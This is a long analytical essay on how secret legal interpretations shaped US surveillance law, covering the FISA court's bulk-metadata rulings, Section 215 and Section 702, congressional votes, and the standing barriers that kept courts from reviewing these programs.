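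Before ruling, Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly sent the government two written questions, one about the First Amendment and one about how long the information would stay useful. She was also briefed on the threat and the proposed collection, with the Attorney General, the directors of the NSA and the FBI, the White House Counsel and the head of OLC attending. All of them worked for the government, which was making the request. She approved the request in an 87-page opinion. The government redacted the opinion's date, but the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *FISA Docket PR-TT ---- (Kollar-Kotelly, J) (2004)* traced it to 14 July 2004 through a later filing that left the date legible.

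In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Opinion and Order*, Kollar-Kotelly relied mainly on the definition's plain words. She reasoned that email addresses are addressing information and that the NSA's equipment was a device or process that recorded them. But another clause requires the order to name the person, if known, who leases or is listed for the line or "other facility" under surveillance, which suggests that Congress was thinking of somebody's telephone line. Kollar-Kotelly answered that the clause does not require such a person to exist, so a pen register can be attached to a facility that belongs to no individual user.

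She also argued that if the definition was ambiguous, it should be read broadly, because Congress had made addressing information easier to obtain in 1998 and again in 2001. Under a narrow definition, the government could not have obtained this metadata, since internet companies generally did not keep it and so could not be ordered to produce it as a business record. She acknowledged that she was approving an "exceptionally broad form of collection" and that the definition in force before the Patriot Act might have required the opposite result.

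This part of the opinion is careful. The statute's text supports applying the provision to email, but it offers less support for collection on this scale. Kollar-Kotelly found no words limiting a pen register to one user's account and took their absence as permission. An opposing lawyer could have answered that Congress had no reason to prohibit something nobody had proposed.

The harder question was how the metadata could be "relevant" to an investigation when most of it had nothing to do with terrorism. According to the board, Kollar-Kotelly accepted that only a very small percentage would be directly relevant, but held that all of it was relevant because the NSA needed the whole collection to find that part. She also deferred to the judgment of senior officials, who had told her why they needed it.

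Her order did limit the program. The NSA could collect only from channels that were relatively likely to carry messages of interest. The government predicted that fewer than half of the messages would come from people with no connection to its targets, although redactions hide the exact connection it meant. Analysts could search the archive only if they had a reasonable suspicion, based on facts they could state, that an address was associated with a target. They could then trace contacts up to two steps away.

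The limit on channels did not last. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the government asked in 2009 or 2010 to collect much more metadata from many more facilities. By the end of the program, the vast majority of the messages, viewed individually, were irrelevant to its purpose. The program ended in 2011, after the NSA concluded that it had limited value. The government published the opinion in November 2013, more than seven years after using the same reasoning to get the phone records.

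### Phone records and Section 215

In December 2005, *The New York Times* revealed the interception of international calls but did not mention that telephone companies were also giving phone records to the NSA, based on presidential orders. The companies began to worry, and reporters at *USA Today* were already investigating. The government decided to get a court order under Section 215 that would compel the companies to cooperate.

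Congress had just amended that section, in March 2006. Before then, the FBI only had to specify that it wanted the records for an authorized investigation. Now it had to state facts showing "reasonable grounds to believe" that the records were "relevant to an authorized investigation". The records also had to be of a kind that a grand jury or a court could demand.

The government's legal memorandum, dated 23 May 2006, relied heavily on the 2004 opinion. The government admitted that a substantial portion of the phone records would have nothing to do with terrorists, but argued that all of the records were relevant to the FBI's investigations because the NSA could trace contacts effectively only if it had the data in bulk. It also argued that Section 215 did not expressly require it to tailor its request, and that the court should defer to the executive branch on threats to national security.

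Judge Malcolm Howard signed the order the next day. It ran to ten pages, most of them rules for handling the records. It stated that the application met the requirements of the statute, and Howard wrote no opinion explaining why. The board later identified several problems that the government's memorandum had not discussed:

- Section 215 provides for the FBI to receive records, but under the order the companies sent them to the NSA.
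- The companies had to hand over new records every day for about 90 days, although the statute does not mention records that do not exist yet.
- Another statute, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, prohibits phone companies from giving customer records to the government except in listed circumstances. An order under Section 215 is not one of them.
- In 2004 the NSA had collected only from selected channels. The phone program had no similar filter, and the memorandum did not address whether this weakened the comparison.

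An opposing lawyer would very likely have raised the first three, because they are visible in the text of the statutes. The government did tell the court about the conflict with the privacy act in late 2008, after the court had been renewing the order about every 90 days for more than two years.

The orders applied to certain companies and covered nearly all of their call records. The court later noted that the program had never collected every call record in the country.

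### How far one query reached

The main safeguard was that an analyst could look up a phone number only after a designated NSA official found a reasonable, articulable suspicion that the number was associated with one of the terrorist organizations named in the order. The orders did not define "associated with", so the NSA wrote its own criteria.

An approved number was called a seed. A query returned every number that had been in contact with the seed, every number in contact with those, and every number in contact with that second group. The 2004 order had allowed only two steps. The government justified the third step by pointing out that phones, unlike email accounts, do not receive mass spam.

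The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board illustrated the effect with a hypothetical seed that had 75 contacts, each of whom had 75 new contacts, and so on:

| Step from the seed | Calculation | New phone numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 75 |
| 2 | 75 × 75 | 5,625 |
| 3 | 75 × 75 × 75 | 421,875 |

The board gave the last figure as "over 420,000". The three steps together give 427,575 numbers from one suspicion, almost 99 percent of them from the third step. The analyst could also see the time and length of each call.

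The calculation assumes that no two people share a contact. Friends and colleagues usually share many, which would make the real total smaller. But the archive went back five years, and many people speak to more than 75 others in that time.

In 2012 the court also approved an automated process that ran queries on every approved seed and put the results in a separate database. Analysts could search that database for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without reasonable suspicion about the number they were looking up. The NSA used almost 300 seeds that year. The board calculated that, on the same assumptions, the database would contain records involving more than 120 million phone numbers.

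The safeguard also failed because the NSA did not always follow it. In January 2009 the Justice Department discovered that the NSA had been checking incoming phone records every day against an "alert list" of almost 18,000 numbers, of which officials had approved fewer than 2,000. The government explained that the NSA had thought the court's rules covered only "archived" data, not records still on their way into the archive. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this reading "strains credulity". In effect the NSA had adopted its own secret interpretation of the court's secret order, and the court did not learn of it for more than two years.

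Walton wrote that he no longer had confidence that the government was doing its utmost to comply. But he let the collection continue because officials had repeatedly told him it was vital to national security. For about six months he required the NSA to get the court's approval for each number it wanted to search, then restored the old system with more detailed rules. The board found no evidence of intentional abuse and attributed the violations to the program's size and complexity. NSA Director Keith Alexander admitted that no single person had understood the whole system.

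### The argument over "relevant"

Snowden's first disclosure, in June 2013, was a FISA court order to the phone company Verizon. The public had known since 2006 that the NSA was collecting phone records, but learned only from this order that the legal basis was Section 215. The government published its first full defense of this use of Section 215 in a white paper on 9 August. On 29 August Judge Claire Eagan wrote the first FISA court opinion explaining why the court approved the program, which was then more than seven years old.

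Eagan's defense in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *BR 13-109 Amended Memorandum Opinion and Primary Order* (2013) differs from that of the white paper, which she noted she had not read. She gave "relevant" its ordinary meaning and followed the 2004 reasoning that all the records were relevant because the terrorists' calls were somewhere among them and the NSA could find those calls only by collecting everything. She also compared Section 215 with a law on criminal investigations that lets the government obtain similar records if it offers "specific and articulable facts" showing that they are "relevant and material". Because Section 215 mentions neither specific facts nor materiality, she concluded that Congress had set a lower standard for it.

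On the Fourth Amendment, she followed *Smith v. Maryland*. She reasoned that if one caller has no right to keep dialed numbers private, grouping millions of callers together does not create one.

In the white paper, the government argued that "relevant" was a legal term with its own history. Courts let the parties to a lawsuit, grand juries and government agencies demand large sets of documents, even when most of the documents prove useless. Sometimes searching an entire database is the only practical way to find the few records that matter. The government argued that Congress knew this when it chose the word, so the word should have the same broad meaning in Section 215. It conceded that none of the earlier cases involved collection on this scale.

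The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had sued within days of the Verizon leak. A district judge, William Pauley, ruled for the government in December 2013. In May 2015, the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, overturned his decision in *ACLU v. Clapper* and held that Section 215 did not authorize the program. It called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted".

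The Second Circuit and the government both took grand jury subpoenas as the model, and both accepted that a subpoena can bring in many useless documents. The government also admitted that a vast amount of the metadata was not directly relevant to anything. The court and the government disagreed about what the records had to be relevant to. The government argued it was enough that the NSA needed the whole database for a technique that would help its terrorism investigations, including at some unknown time in the future. The Second Circuit required a connection to a specific, defined inquiry, and held that the government could not collect records "only because they may become relevant to a possible authorized investigation in the future".

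In one of the board's examples, investigators who suspect a doctor of fraud can demand all of that doctor's billing records, including the legitimate bills, because the suspicion determines which records they ask for. The government's theory would let them collect every doctor's bills now and decide later whom to suspect.

According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that filed briefs in the case, the judges also observed that no grand jury subpoena had ever covered records "that do not yet exist". They thought Congress would have used much clearer words for such a large change, since it does not "hide elephants in mouseholes", a phrase from an earlier Supreme Court case. They rejected the argument that Congress had ratified the reading by renewing the statute.

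The government's best answer is that terrorism investigations are different. The FBI had open investigations into the organizations named in the orders, partly to find members nobody had identified, and an investigator cannot say in advance whose records will help with that. But terrorists also use banks, hotels and libraries, so by the same logic everybody's transactions would become relevant once the government had a computer that could search them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit rules, mostly symbolically*, a post on a law professors' blog, argued similarly that any federal prosecutor could have demanded all the records of every phone company by claiming to need them for one criminal case. The rule about suspicion does not solve this problem, because it applied only when analysts searched the records, and the statute limits what the government may collect.

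In January 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had voted three to two for the same conclusion the Second Circuit later reached. The dissenters, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, thought the government's reading was at least reasonable and pointed out that more than a dozen FISA judges had accepted it. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because those judges had heard only the government, and until August 2013 none of them had written an opinion explaining why the records were relevant. Pauley's agreement with the government is better evidence for the dissenters, because he heard both sides. The reading was therefore arguable, but the Second Circuit, which also heard both sides, rejected it on appeal.

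The Second Circuit did not order the NSA to stop bulk collection, because Section 215 was due to expire within weeks. In June 2015 Congress banned bulk collection under the section, effective after a six-month transition. Later that month Michael Mosman, a judge on the FISA court, disagreed with the Second Circuit's ruling, which did not bind his court, and let the collection continue through the transition.

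### Whether the program worked

The program's usefulness mattered to its legality. The FISA court had found the records relevant because bulk collection was necessary, and its only evidence of this was officials' sworn statements. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was able to check their claim. After the leaks, the intelligence agencies had listed 54 cases in which Section 215 or Section 702 had contributed to a success. The board examined the classified evidence for each of the 12 cases that involved Section 215.

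The board sorted the twelve cases into overlapping groups. In five, the phone records helped to show that a foreign suspect or plot had no connection to the United States. In seven, they added or confirmed details about people the government already knew of, and in four they gave the FBI quick leads in an urgent investigation. In one, the records arguably identified an unknown suspect. The board knew of no case in which the records had directly helped to discover or stop a terrorist attack, and found no threat to the United States where the program had made "a concrete difference" to the outcome of an investigation.

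The unknown suspect was Basaaly Moalin, who lived in San Diego. In 2007 the NSA found an indirect link between his phone and a number in Somalia associated with the militant group al-Shabaab. The FBI had investigated Moalin years earlier and closed the case for lack of information. It reopened the case, and in 2013 a court convicted him and three others of sending money to the group. The board thought the FBI might well have found him without the program, because his number was already linked to other open investigations.

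Officials had more often cited Najibullah Zazi's plan to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA discovered that plot by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. The phone records later produced an unknown number for one of Zazi's accomplices, but the FBI already knew about the accomplice.

The dissenters thought this test was too narrow. Cook argued that ruling people out is valuable because it lets investigators concentrate on real threats. Brand compared the archive to something kept for an emergency, because it might prove useful only during the next large plot, when analysts would need to search several companies' records at once. She also cited evidence that the program could have helped prevent the September 11 attacks. One hijacker, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had called an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen from San Diego in 2000. The NSA listened to the calls but did not know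 where they came from.

Brand was right that seven years without a major success do not prove that a tool for rare emergencies is useless. But the hijacker's case is weaker support than it first appears. The CIA already knew that Mihdhar had a visa for the United States and did not tell the FBI. The majority also thought the government could have started from the safe house's number and found the San Diego number without collecting the whole nation's records. Where the records had produced something new in the twelve cases, the majority saw little sign that ordinary, targeted requests would have failed. If the majority was right, bulk collection may have been convenient, but it was not necessary, as the FISA court's theory of relevance required it to be.

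### Calls, emails and the word "facility"

The interception of the content of calls and emails was the last part of Stellar Wind to come under the court's supervision. FISA was much stricter here. Besides approving the target, a judge had to find probable cause that a foreign power or its agent was using, or was about to use, each facility at which the surveillance was "directed". In practice, a facility usually meant a phone number or an email address. The NSA was monitoring thousands of these abroad and wanted to add new ones quickly, without going to a judge for each.

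The government solved this problem by defining the facility more broadly, as the limited number of gateways through which international communications enter and leave the United States. These gateways carry the traffic of huge numbers of people, including al-Qaeda's members, so probable cause was easy to show. Under this theory, a judge would approve surveillance of the gateways once, and the NSA would then decide for itself which numbers and addresses to pick out of the traffic.

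The NSA would still need probable cause for each target it chose, but the requirement would come from its minimization procedures, the rules FISA requires to limit what an agency keeps and shares about Americans. The government now proposed to use those rules for choosing targets, a decision FISA had left to the judge.

Kollar-Kotelly's 2004 decision that a facility need not belong to an individual user offered the government some support. But she was interpreting the pen-register provision, which covers only metadata and does not require probable cause.

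On 10 January 2007 Howard, the judge who had signed the first phone-records order, accepted the theory for numbers and addresses abroad, but those inside the United States still needed the court's individual approval. A week later Gonzales, by then Attorney General, told senators that the interception program would operate under court orders and that Bush would not renew his own authorization. Gonzales called the orders innovative and complex, but did not explain how the judge had read the statute.

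The orders expired after about 90 days, and the request to renew them went to a different judge, Roger Vinson, who rejected the theory on 3 April 2007. He reasoned that the surveillance was directed at the phone numbers and email addresses, because they determined whose communications the NSA acquired, and not at the gateway, which was where the NSA acquired them. In his view, FISA therefore required a judge to find probable cause for each number and address, and the government could not transfer that decision to the NSA by writing it into the minimization procedures.

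Vinson had the better reading. Nearly every foreign power and terrorist group uses the international network, so under the government's theory the requirement to examine each facility would have excluded almost nothing. His refusal also counts in the court's favor, because he reached it without hearing from an opposing lawyer. As with Yoo's memo, the objection came when a second person had to take responsibility for the interpretation. It came sooner here because the orders expired and another judge happened to be on duty.

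At the end of May, Vinson approved a compromise. The court would rule on the foreign numbers and addresses, but the NSA could add newly discovered ones in some circumstances and report them afterwards. Mike McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, considered this unworkable. In August he told a Texas newspaper that one judge had approved the surveillance, a second had interpreted the law differently, and the government had lost a significant part of its capability as a result.

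The government had already asked Congress for legislation, and on 5 August 2007 Bush signed the Protect America Act, a temporary law that allowed surveillance without individual court orders of people reasonably believed to be abroad. Section 702 replaced it in 2008 and kept that basic arrangement. The government did not publish Howard's and Vinson's rulings until December 2014, after *The New York Times* sued for them.

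## How Congress votes on laws whose meaning is classified

Congress gave Section 215 and Section 702 expiry dates, so legislators had to vote on them again every few years. When they renewed Section 215 in February 2010, the FISA court had been treating nearly every American's phone records as "relevant" for almost four years. The executive branch and the committee chairs chose which legislators to tell about this.

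### Who learns of an interpretation

The smallest audience is the "Gang of Eight", which consists of the party leaders in both chambers and the senior Republican and Democrat on each intelligence committee. In extraordinary circumstances, the National Security Act lets a president tell only these eight about a covert action. The Bush administration mostly kept its early briefings on Stellar Wind within this group. But Stellar Wind was a surveillance program, and the Congressional Research Service, which advises legislators, concluded in January 2006 that limiting the briefings this way appeared inconsistent with the law. By the inspectors general's count, the NSA gave legislators and their staff about 49 briefings on the program up to January 2007, only 17 of them before *The New York Times* revealed it.

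A legislator in this group could do little with what he heard. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to Cheney by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program because the security rules kept him from consulting staff or counsel. He kept a sealed copy as proof that he had raised the matter. Participants later disagreed about what the leaders had said. Gonzales testified that the leaders' consensus was that the program should continue when they met at the White House on 10 March 2004, hours before he went to Ashcroft's hospital bed. Three of the Democrats who had been there publicly disputed his account.

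The intelligence and judiciary committees are a larger group, with cleared lawyers on their staffs. Since 2008 the Attorney General has had to send them, within 45 days, any FISA court opinion containing a significant interpretation of FISA. The phone-records program began before that rule. According to the Justice Department's 2013 white paper, all four committees had received the program's original application and order by December 2008, two and a half years after the judge signed the order.

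Members outside the intelligence committees have to go and read the classified material themselves. Any senator may review the classified annex to the yearly intelligence bill under the committee's rules, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 2342, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). House members outside the intelligence committee must ask the committee for access, and it can refuse. In 2013, after the Snowden leaks, it refused Representative Alan Grayson's request for material on the NSA's programs.

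In an April 2026 floor speech, *FISA* (2026), Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned his colleagues that several administrations had relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702 that directly affects Americans' privacy. The Director of National Intelligence had refused to publish the interpretation, so Wyden wrote a classified explanation and left it in a secure reading room for other senators. Senators who read such a document cannot discuss it with constituents, outside lawyers or most of their own aides.

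### The renewals of 2010 and 2011

In December 2009 the Justice Department sent the intelligence committees a five-page classified paper about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and internet metadata. It wanted the committees to offer the paper to every member of Congress before the vote on Section 215. The department disclosed that the court's orders covered "substantially all" of the calls the companies handled, including calls made entirely within the United States. It gave much less space to the legal argument for treating those records as relevant.

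The department required members to read the paper in a secure committee office during a limited period, and it barred them from copying it or taking their notes away. Among aides, only those with clearances who worked for the leadership or certain committees could see it. Executive branch officials would be nearby at set times to answer questions.

Both committees told members that the paper was available. In February 2010 the Senate extended Section 215 for a year by voice vote, and the House agreed by 315 to 97. There is no public count of how many members had read the paper before voting.

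The department sent an updated paper in February 2011. The Senate committee again invited all senators to read it, but the House committee, now chaired by the Republican Mike Rogers, reportedly did not pass it on to other members. Representative Justin Amash made this public in August 2013. The committee's defenders replied that it had held closed briefings where members could ask officials about the Patriot Act. The briefings were a poor substitute for the paper, because members had to know enough about the program to ask about it. More than 90 representatives had joined the House in January 2011, so most of them had not had a chance to read the first paper either.

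Congress renewed Section 215 for four more years on 26 May 2011, hours before it was due to expire. The vote was 72 to 23 in the Senate and 250 to 153 in the House.

### What senators could say in public

That day Wyden told the Senate that when Americans found out how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Mark Udall, a Colorado Democrat on the same committee, gave a similar warning. The two had proposed an amendment declaring that officials should not secretly reinterpret public laws, but they withdrew it after the committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, promised a hearing.

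Classification rules kept both men from naming the disputed word or describing the records, so their warning contained almost nothing that others could check. A skeptical colleague could visit the reading room, but a reporter or a voter had to decide whether to trust the two senators without being told what worried them.

The Justice Department rejected the phrase "secret law" in an October 2011 letter to the senators, pointing out that the FISA court supervised the activity and that the committees knew about it. Both points were true, but they concerned who had approved the interpretation, and the senators' complaint was that the public could not read it.

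At an open hearing on 12 March 2013, Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, whether the NSA collected "any type of data at all" on millions of Americans. Wyden's office had sent Clapper the question the day before. "No, sir," Clapper testified. "Not wittingly."

After the leak in June, Clapper first told NBC that he had answered in the "least untruthful" manner he could, which implies that he had understood the question. Later that month he wrote to Feinstein that his answer had been "clearly erroneous". He said he had been thinking of the content of communications collected under Section 702 and had not thought of Section 215. The two explanations are hard to reconcile. His general counsel, Robert Litt, later said that Clapper had learned of the mistake soon after the hearing. According to Litt, the office told Wyden's staff but could not correct the testimony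 publicly because the program was classified.

The committee's members had access to documents showing that Clapper's answer was wrong, so he probably misled few of them. He did mislead the public, and his answer stood for 12 weeks. A senator who knew it was false could not correct it without revealing classified information.

### Whether Congress had ratified the reading

After the leak, the government argued that Congress had approved its interpretation in 2010 and 2011. It relied on ratification, the presumption that Congress adopts an existing interpretation when it re-enacts a statute unchanged. The Supreme Court stated the rule in *Lorillard v. Pons* (1978). Legislators who dislike a reading the courts have settled on can change the words when the statute comes up again, so leaving the words alone suggests consent.

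Judge Eagan accepted this argument in her August 2013 opinion for the FISA court. She thought the case for ratification was stronger than usual because the executive branch had made a special effort to offer members a description of the program. She saw no need to ask how many had read it, since a court looks at what Congress does as a body. Judge Pauley also found ratification that December, though he knew the House committee had not shared the 2011 paper.

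More broadly, the government replied to its critics that it had fully informed the committees and that any member could have read the papers. This was largely true of the Senate in 2010 and 2011 and of the House in 2010, but not of the House in 2011, unless a closed briefing counts as equivalent to reading the papers.

The Second Circuit rejected the ratification argument in May 2015. It noted that only a limited group of legislators fully understood the program and its legal basis, and that neither Congress nor the public had been able to debate whether the FISA court was right. The judges wrote that finding ratification in these circumstances "would ignore reality". They added that the controversy after the leak showed that Congress had not quietly accepted an undisputed interpretation. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had also rejected ratification in 2014, partly because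 re-enacting a statute cannot make valid a reading that its text does not support.

In *On the Second Circuit's Section 215 Decision* (2015), David Kris, who had led the Justice Department's national security division from 2009 to 2011, thought the ruling rested on a judgment that Congress cannot ratify an interpretation the public does not know about. He suggested that the best policy defense of such a rule is that courts should be wary of ratification anyway, because it changes what a statute means without changing its words.

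Eagan had a fair point about counting readers, since legislators seldom read the court opinions behind an ordinary statute and judges apply the presumption anyway. But other people read those opinions for them. A company that loses a case hires lobbyists, law professors write articles, and voters complain. Nobody outside the government could do this for Section 215, so the Second Circuit had good reason not to equate a paper in a locked room with a published opinion.

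### Votes before and after the leak

If secrecy affected the outcome, votes should have changed once the public knew. Three House votes allow a rough comparison:

| Date | Proposal | Republicans (yes–no) | Democrats (yes–no) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2011 | Renew Section 215 and two other powers | 196–31 | 54–122 | 250–153 |
| July 2013 | Cut off funds for bulk collection of phone records | 94–134 | 111–83 | 205–217 |
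| May 2015 | Ban bulk collection and extend the expiring powers | 196–47 | 142–41 | 338–88 |

Amash and the Democrat John Conyers offered the 2013 proposal as an amendment to a defense spending bill, seven weeks after the first leak. It would have barred the NSA from using Section 215 to collect records of people who were not under investigation. The White House opposed it, and NSA Director Keith Alexander spent hours lobbying members. The amendment failed, but it would have passed if seven opponents had switched sides.

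About 38 percent of voting representatives opposed renewal in 2011, and about 49 percent voted to restrict the program in 2013. Republicans accounted for the whole increase, since slightly fewer Democrats voted for the restriction than had opposed renewal. One Republican who switched was Jim Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Patriot Act in 2001 and supported its renewal in 2011. After the leak he said that Congress had never meant to allow bulk collection, and he sponsored the bill that became the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015.

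The House passed that act on 13 May 2015, and the Senate passed it on 2 June by 67 to 32. The act required the government to ask phone companies for records using a specific term, such as a phone number, and left most of the records with the companies. Some of the 88 representatives who voted no, including Amash, thought it did not go far enough.

An obvious weakness of this comparison is that members were voting on different questions. In 2011, they could vote against bulk collection only by also voting to end two other powers and every ordinary use of Section 215. The 2013 amendment was narrower and so easier to support.

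By 2015, the oversight board had also found little evidence that the program worked. President Obama had proposed in early 2014 to leave the records with the phone companies, so members could ban bulk collection without defying the White House. The Second Circuit ruled against the program six days before the House vote, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Potential Impact of the Second Circuit's Ruling Against Bulk Collection* predicted that the decision would substantially affect the debate.

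The ruling cannot explain most of the shift, because the House had already passed an earlier version of the act by 303 to 121 in May 2014. Several other causes depended on the leak. The board investigated the program because legislators and the President asked it to after Snowden's disclosures. The plaintiffs could sue because the Verizon order showed that the government had collected their records. emptywheel's *2nd Circuit Rules Phone Dragnet Exceeds Section 215* (2015) quoted the judges as saying that the plaintiffs "need not speculate" about that collection.

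Snowden's documents also exposed much of the surveillance conducted under Section 702, yet Congress renewed that law in January 2018, by 256 to 164 in the House and 65 to 34 in the Senate. Congress kept the program that officials could show was useful and ended bulk collection under Section 215, whose value was doubtful, so disclosure had not turned legislators against surveillance in general. Secrecy therefore probably did change the outcome for Section 215, by delaying that choice for several years. However, the failed 2013 amendment suggests that public knowledge alone would not have ended bulk collection quickly.

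Congress also showed in 2015 that it could authorize bulk collection openly. Judge Sack of the Second Circuit had pointed out in a separate opinion that legislators could in effect overrule the court's decision, because it rested on a statute rather than the Constitution. In October, the same court held that the new act authorized bulk collection during its 180-day transition and refused to stop the collection early (Jurecic, 2015, *CA2 Denies Injunctive Relief in ACLU v. Clapper*).

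### The 2024 definition of a service provider

The classified interpretation of Section 215 was broader than the public text suggested. In 2024, by contrast, Congress passed very broad language for what officials described as a narrow classified purpose.

Section 702 lets the government compel an "electronic communication service provider" to help with surveillance. An unnamed company challenged an order, and in 2022 the FISA court ruled that the company did not qualify as one for the services in question. The FISA Court of Review affirmed that decision in 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Release of 2022 FISC Opinion and Order*. The government published both rulings in August 2023 but redacted the type of service. The Intercept (2024) reported that Senator Chris Van Hollen later said on the Senate floor that the company was a data center.

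The government asked Congress for new authority. The old definition ended with a general clause covering other communication service providers with access to people's communications. The House extended the definition to other service providers with access to equipment that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. Read literally, this could include a commercial landlord or a computer repairer. The bill exempted homes, hotels, restaurants and some community buildings, which suggests that the basic definition was broad.

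Assistant Attorney General Carlos Uriarte wrote to senators on 17 April 2024 that the drafters had kept the wording general to avoid "unnecessarily alerting foreign adversaries to sensitive collection techniques". He promised that the government would use the new definition only for the type of service in the court case, and said the Justice Department would name the few companies concerned in a classified appendix and report to Congress every six months. He also emphasized that the government still could not target anybody inside the United States, but the critics were mainly worried about whom the government could force to help it.

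Wyden proposed deleting the new definition. The Senate debated his amendment on 19 April, with Section 702 due to expire at midnight, and allowed the two sides two minutes in total. The Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) records the exchange. Marco Rubio, the senior Republican on the intelligence committee, argued that the provision was "pretty narrowly tailored even though it is written in the way it is". He said it was hard to discuss in public, but that all members had been able to read the classified information for five or six days. Wyden replied that a narrow provision would not have needed so many exceptions. The Senate rejected his amendment by 34 to 58 and passed the bill shortly after midnight.

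Rubio's defense was stronger than any the government could make for 2011. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that Justice Department officials had visited individual lawmakers to explain the provision and share documents, besides leaving papers in a secure room. Senators who voted for the definition probably knew that its wording was broader than its purpose. But the public did not know the purpose, and the statute did not limit the government to it. Wyden told the Senate that the department's promise did not bind that administration, let alone a future one.

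Mark Warner, the committee's chair, promised before the vote to narrow the definition later that year. On 2 May, after the bill had become law, he put an explanatory statement in the Congressional Record to the effect that Congress intended the definition to cover only the type of provider in the court case. A court would probably give this statement little weight against the statute's plain words, since one committee wrote it after the vote.

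His proposed fix would have written that limit into law. According to the text published by Restore the Fourth, a civil liberties group, the government could use the expanded definition only against "a provider of the type of service at issue in the covered opinions". The bill identified those opinions by their judges and release date, with "[REDACTED]" in place of the company's name and the case numbers. A citizen could therefore have read the whole statute and looked up the rulings it cited without learning to whom it applied.

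The repair would still have been an improvement, because a secret limit that a judge can enforce protects people better than a promise in a letter. Each company receiving an order would have gotten a summary of the services covered. The government would have had to send the order to the FISA court within seven days, and the court could have canceled it if the company did not qualify. But naming the type of provider in the statute would have given the same protection without making the law's meaning secret.

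The repair never became law. The Senate committee included it in its 2024 intelligence bill, but the House committee left it out, according to The Record's *No FISA fix in annual intelligence policy bill approved by House panel*. Negotiators merged the intelligence bill into the yearly defense bill and released a compromise in December without the repair, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group. Warner's spokesperson pointed to reports that Republicans had blocked it.

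Representative Andy Biggs revived the idea in April 2026. His *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (Biggs, 2026) would have applied the same limit until the end of the year and then removed the expanded definition. It also would have required the Director of National Intelligence to review within 180 days whether the type of provider still needed to be secret, considering the public interest in open laws and the fact that the information had already become public.

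Section 702 lapsed in June without these changes. The broad definition lapsed with it, except for orders already in force, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). In November, supporters were trying to restore Section 702 through the defense bill before the new Congress took office, Baratta reported in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026). Warner was among them, according to Sledge. If Congress restores the old text unchanged, the broad definition will return without the limit Warner promised.

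## Why courts rarely test a secret interpretation

Judges outside the FISA court usually see a classified interpretation only if somebody sues over the program it supports. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means a concrete personal injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Believing that officials have misread a statute is not enough. In a surveillance case, the injury is the collection of the plaintiff's own calls or messages, but intelligence agencies do not tell people when they collect their communications.

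### Proving that the government was watching

Lawyers, journalists and human rights organizations challenged Section 702 on the day Bush signed it in July 2008. They regularly talked to people abroad whom the NSA was likely to monitor. The government had already intercepted about 10,000 phone calls and 20,000 emails involving one lawyer's client.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that none of them had standing. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a future injury must be "certainly impending", and he listed what would have to happen before the plaintiffs suffered one:

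1. The government decides to target foreigners with whom the plaintiffs communicate.
2. It uses Section 702 rather than some other power.
3. The FISA court approves the government's procedures.
4. The NSA succeeds in intercepting the targets' communications.
5. The plaintiffs' own messages are among them.

The third step was hardly in doubt. Justice Stephen Breyer argued for the dissenters that the other steps were also very likely, given whom the plaintiffs talked to and how much the government wanted to listen. But the plaintiffs could not prove it because the evidence was classified.

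The government could have told a judge in private whether it had monitored the plaintiffs. Alito rejected this idea because a terrorist could then sue and learn from the court's decision whether he was a target. The objection is serious, but it meant that secrecy about a fact, whom the NSA was watching, prevented a ruling on the law.

Alito denied that he was putting Section 702 beyond review, because prosecutors who use evidence derived from the surveillance must notify the defendant, who can then challenge it. The Solicitor General had assured the court of this, but prosecutors had not notified any defendant about Section 702 since 2008. The Justice Department changed its practice in October 2013, after the Snowden leaks, and began notifying defendants. Public courts examined Section 702 only because this change led some defendants to challenge it. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld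 the surveillance in one of these cases.

The plaintiffs in the phone-records case had better evidence. According to the ACLU, the leaked order applied to a Verizon subsidiary, and the ACLU was one of the subsidiary's customers. The ACLU therefore had standing, so the Second Circuit could rule on the program.

Other plaintiffs could not use the leak so easily. Larry Klayman, a conservative lawyer, persuaded a district judge in December 2013 that the program was probably unconstitutional. But he and his fellow plaintiffs were customers of Verizon Wireless, which the leaked order did not cover. In August 2015 the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) overturned the judge's order because they had not adequately shown that the NSA had collected their own records.

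The phone companies knew they had received orders, but Judge Eagan noted in 2013 that none of them had ever challenged one. They had little reason to, since the law protected them from their customers' lawsuits if they complied in good faith. One company objected in January 2014, and the FISA court ruled against it.

Basaaly Moalin, the San Diego man whom the FBI had identified with help from the phone records, got a ruling by appealing his conviction. He learned of the records' role only after he was convicted, when officials defending the program publicly cited his case. In September 2020 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, held that the program had violated FISA, but it upheld his conviction because the records had not tainted the evidence at his trial. The ruling came more than 14 years after the first order, and the program had already ended.

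### When the evidence is a state secret

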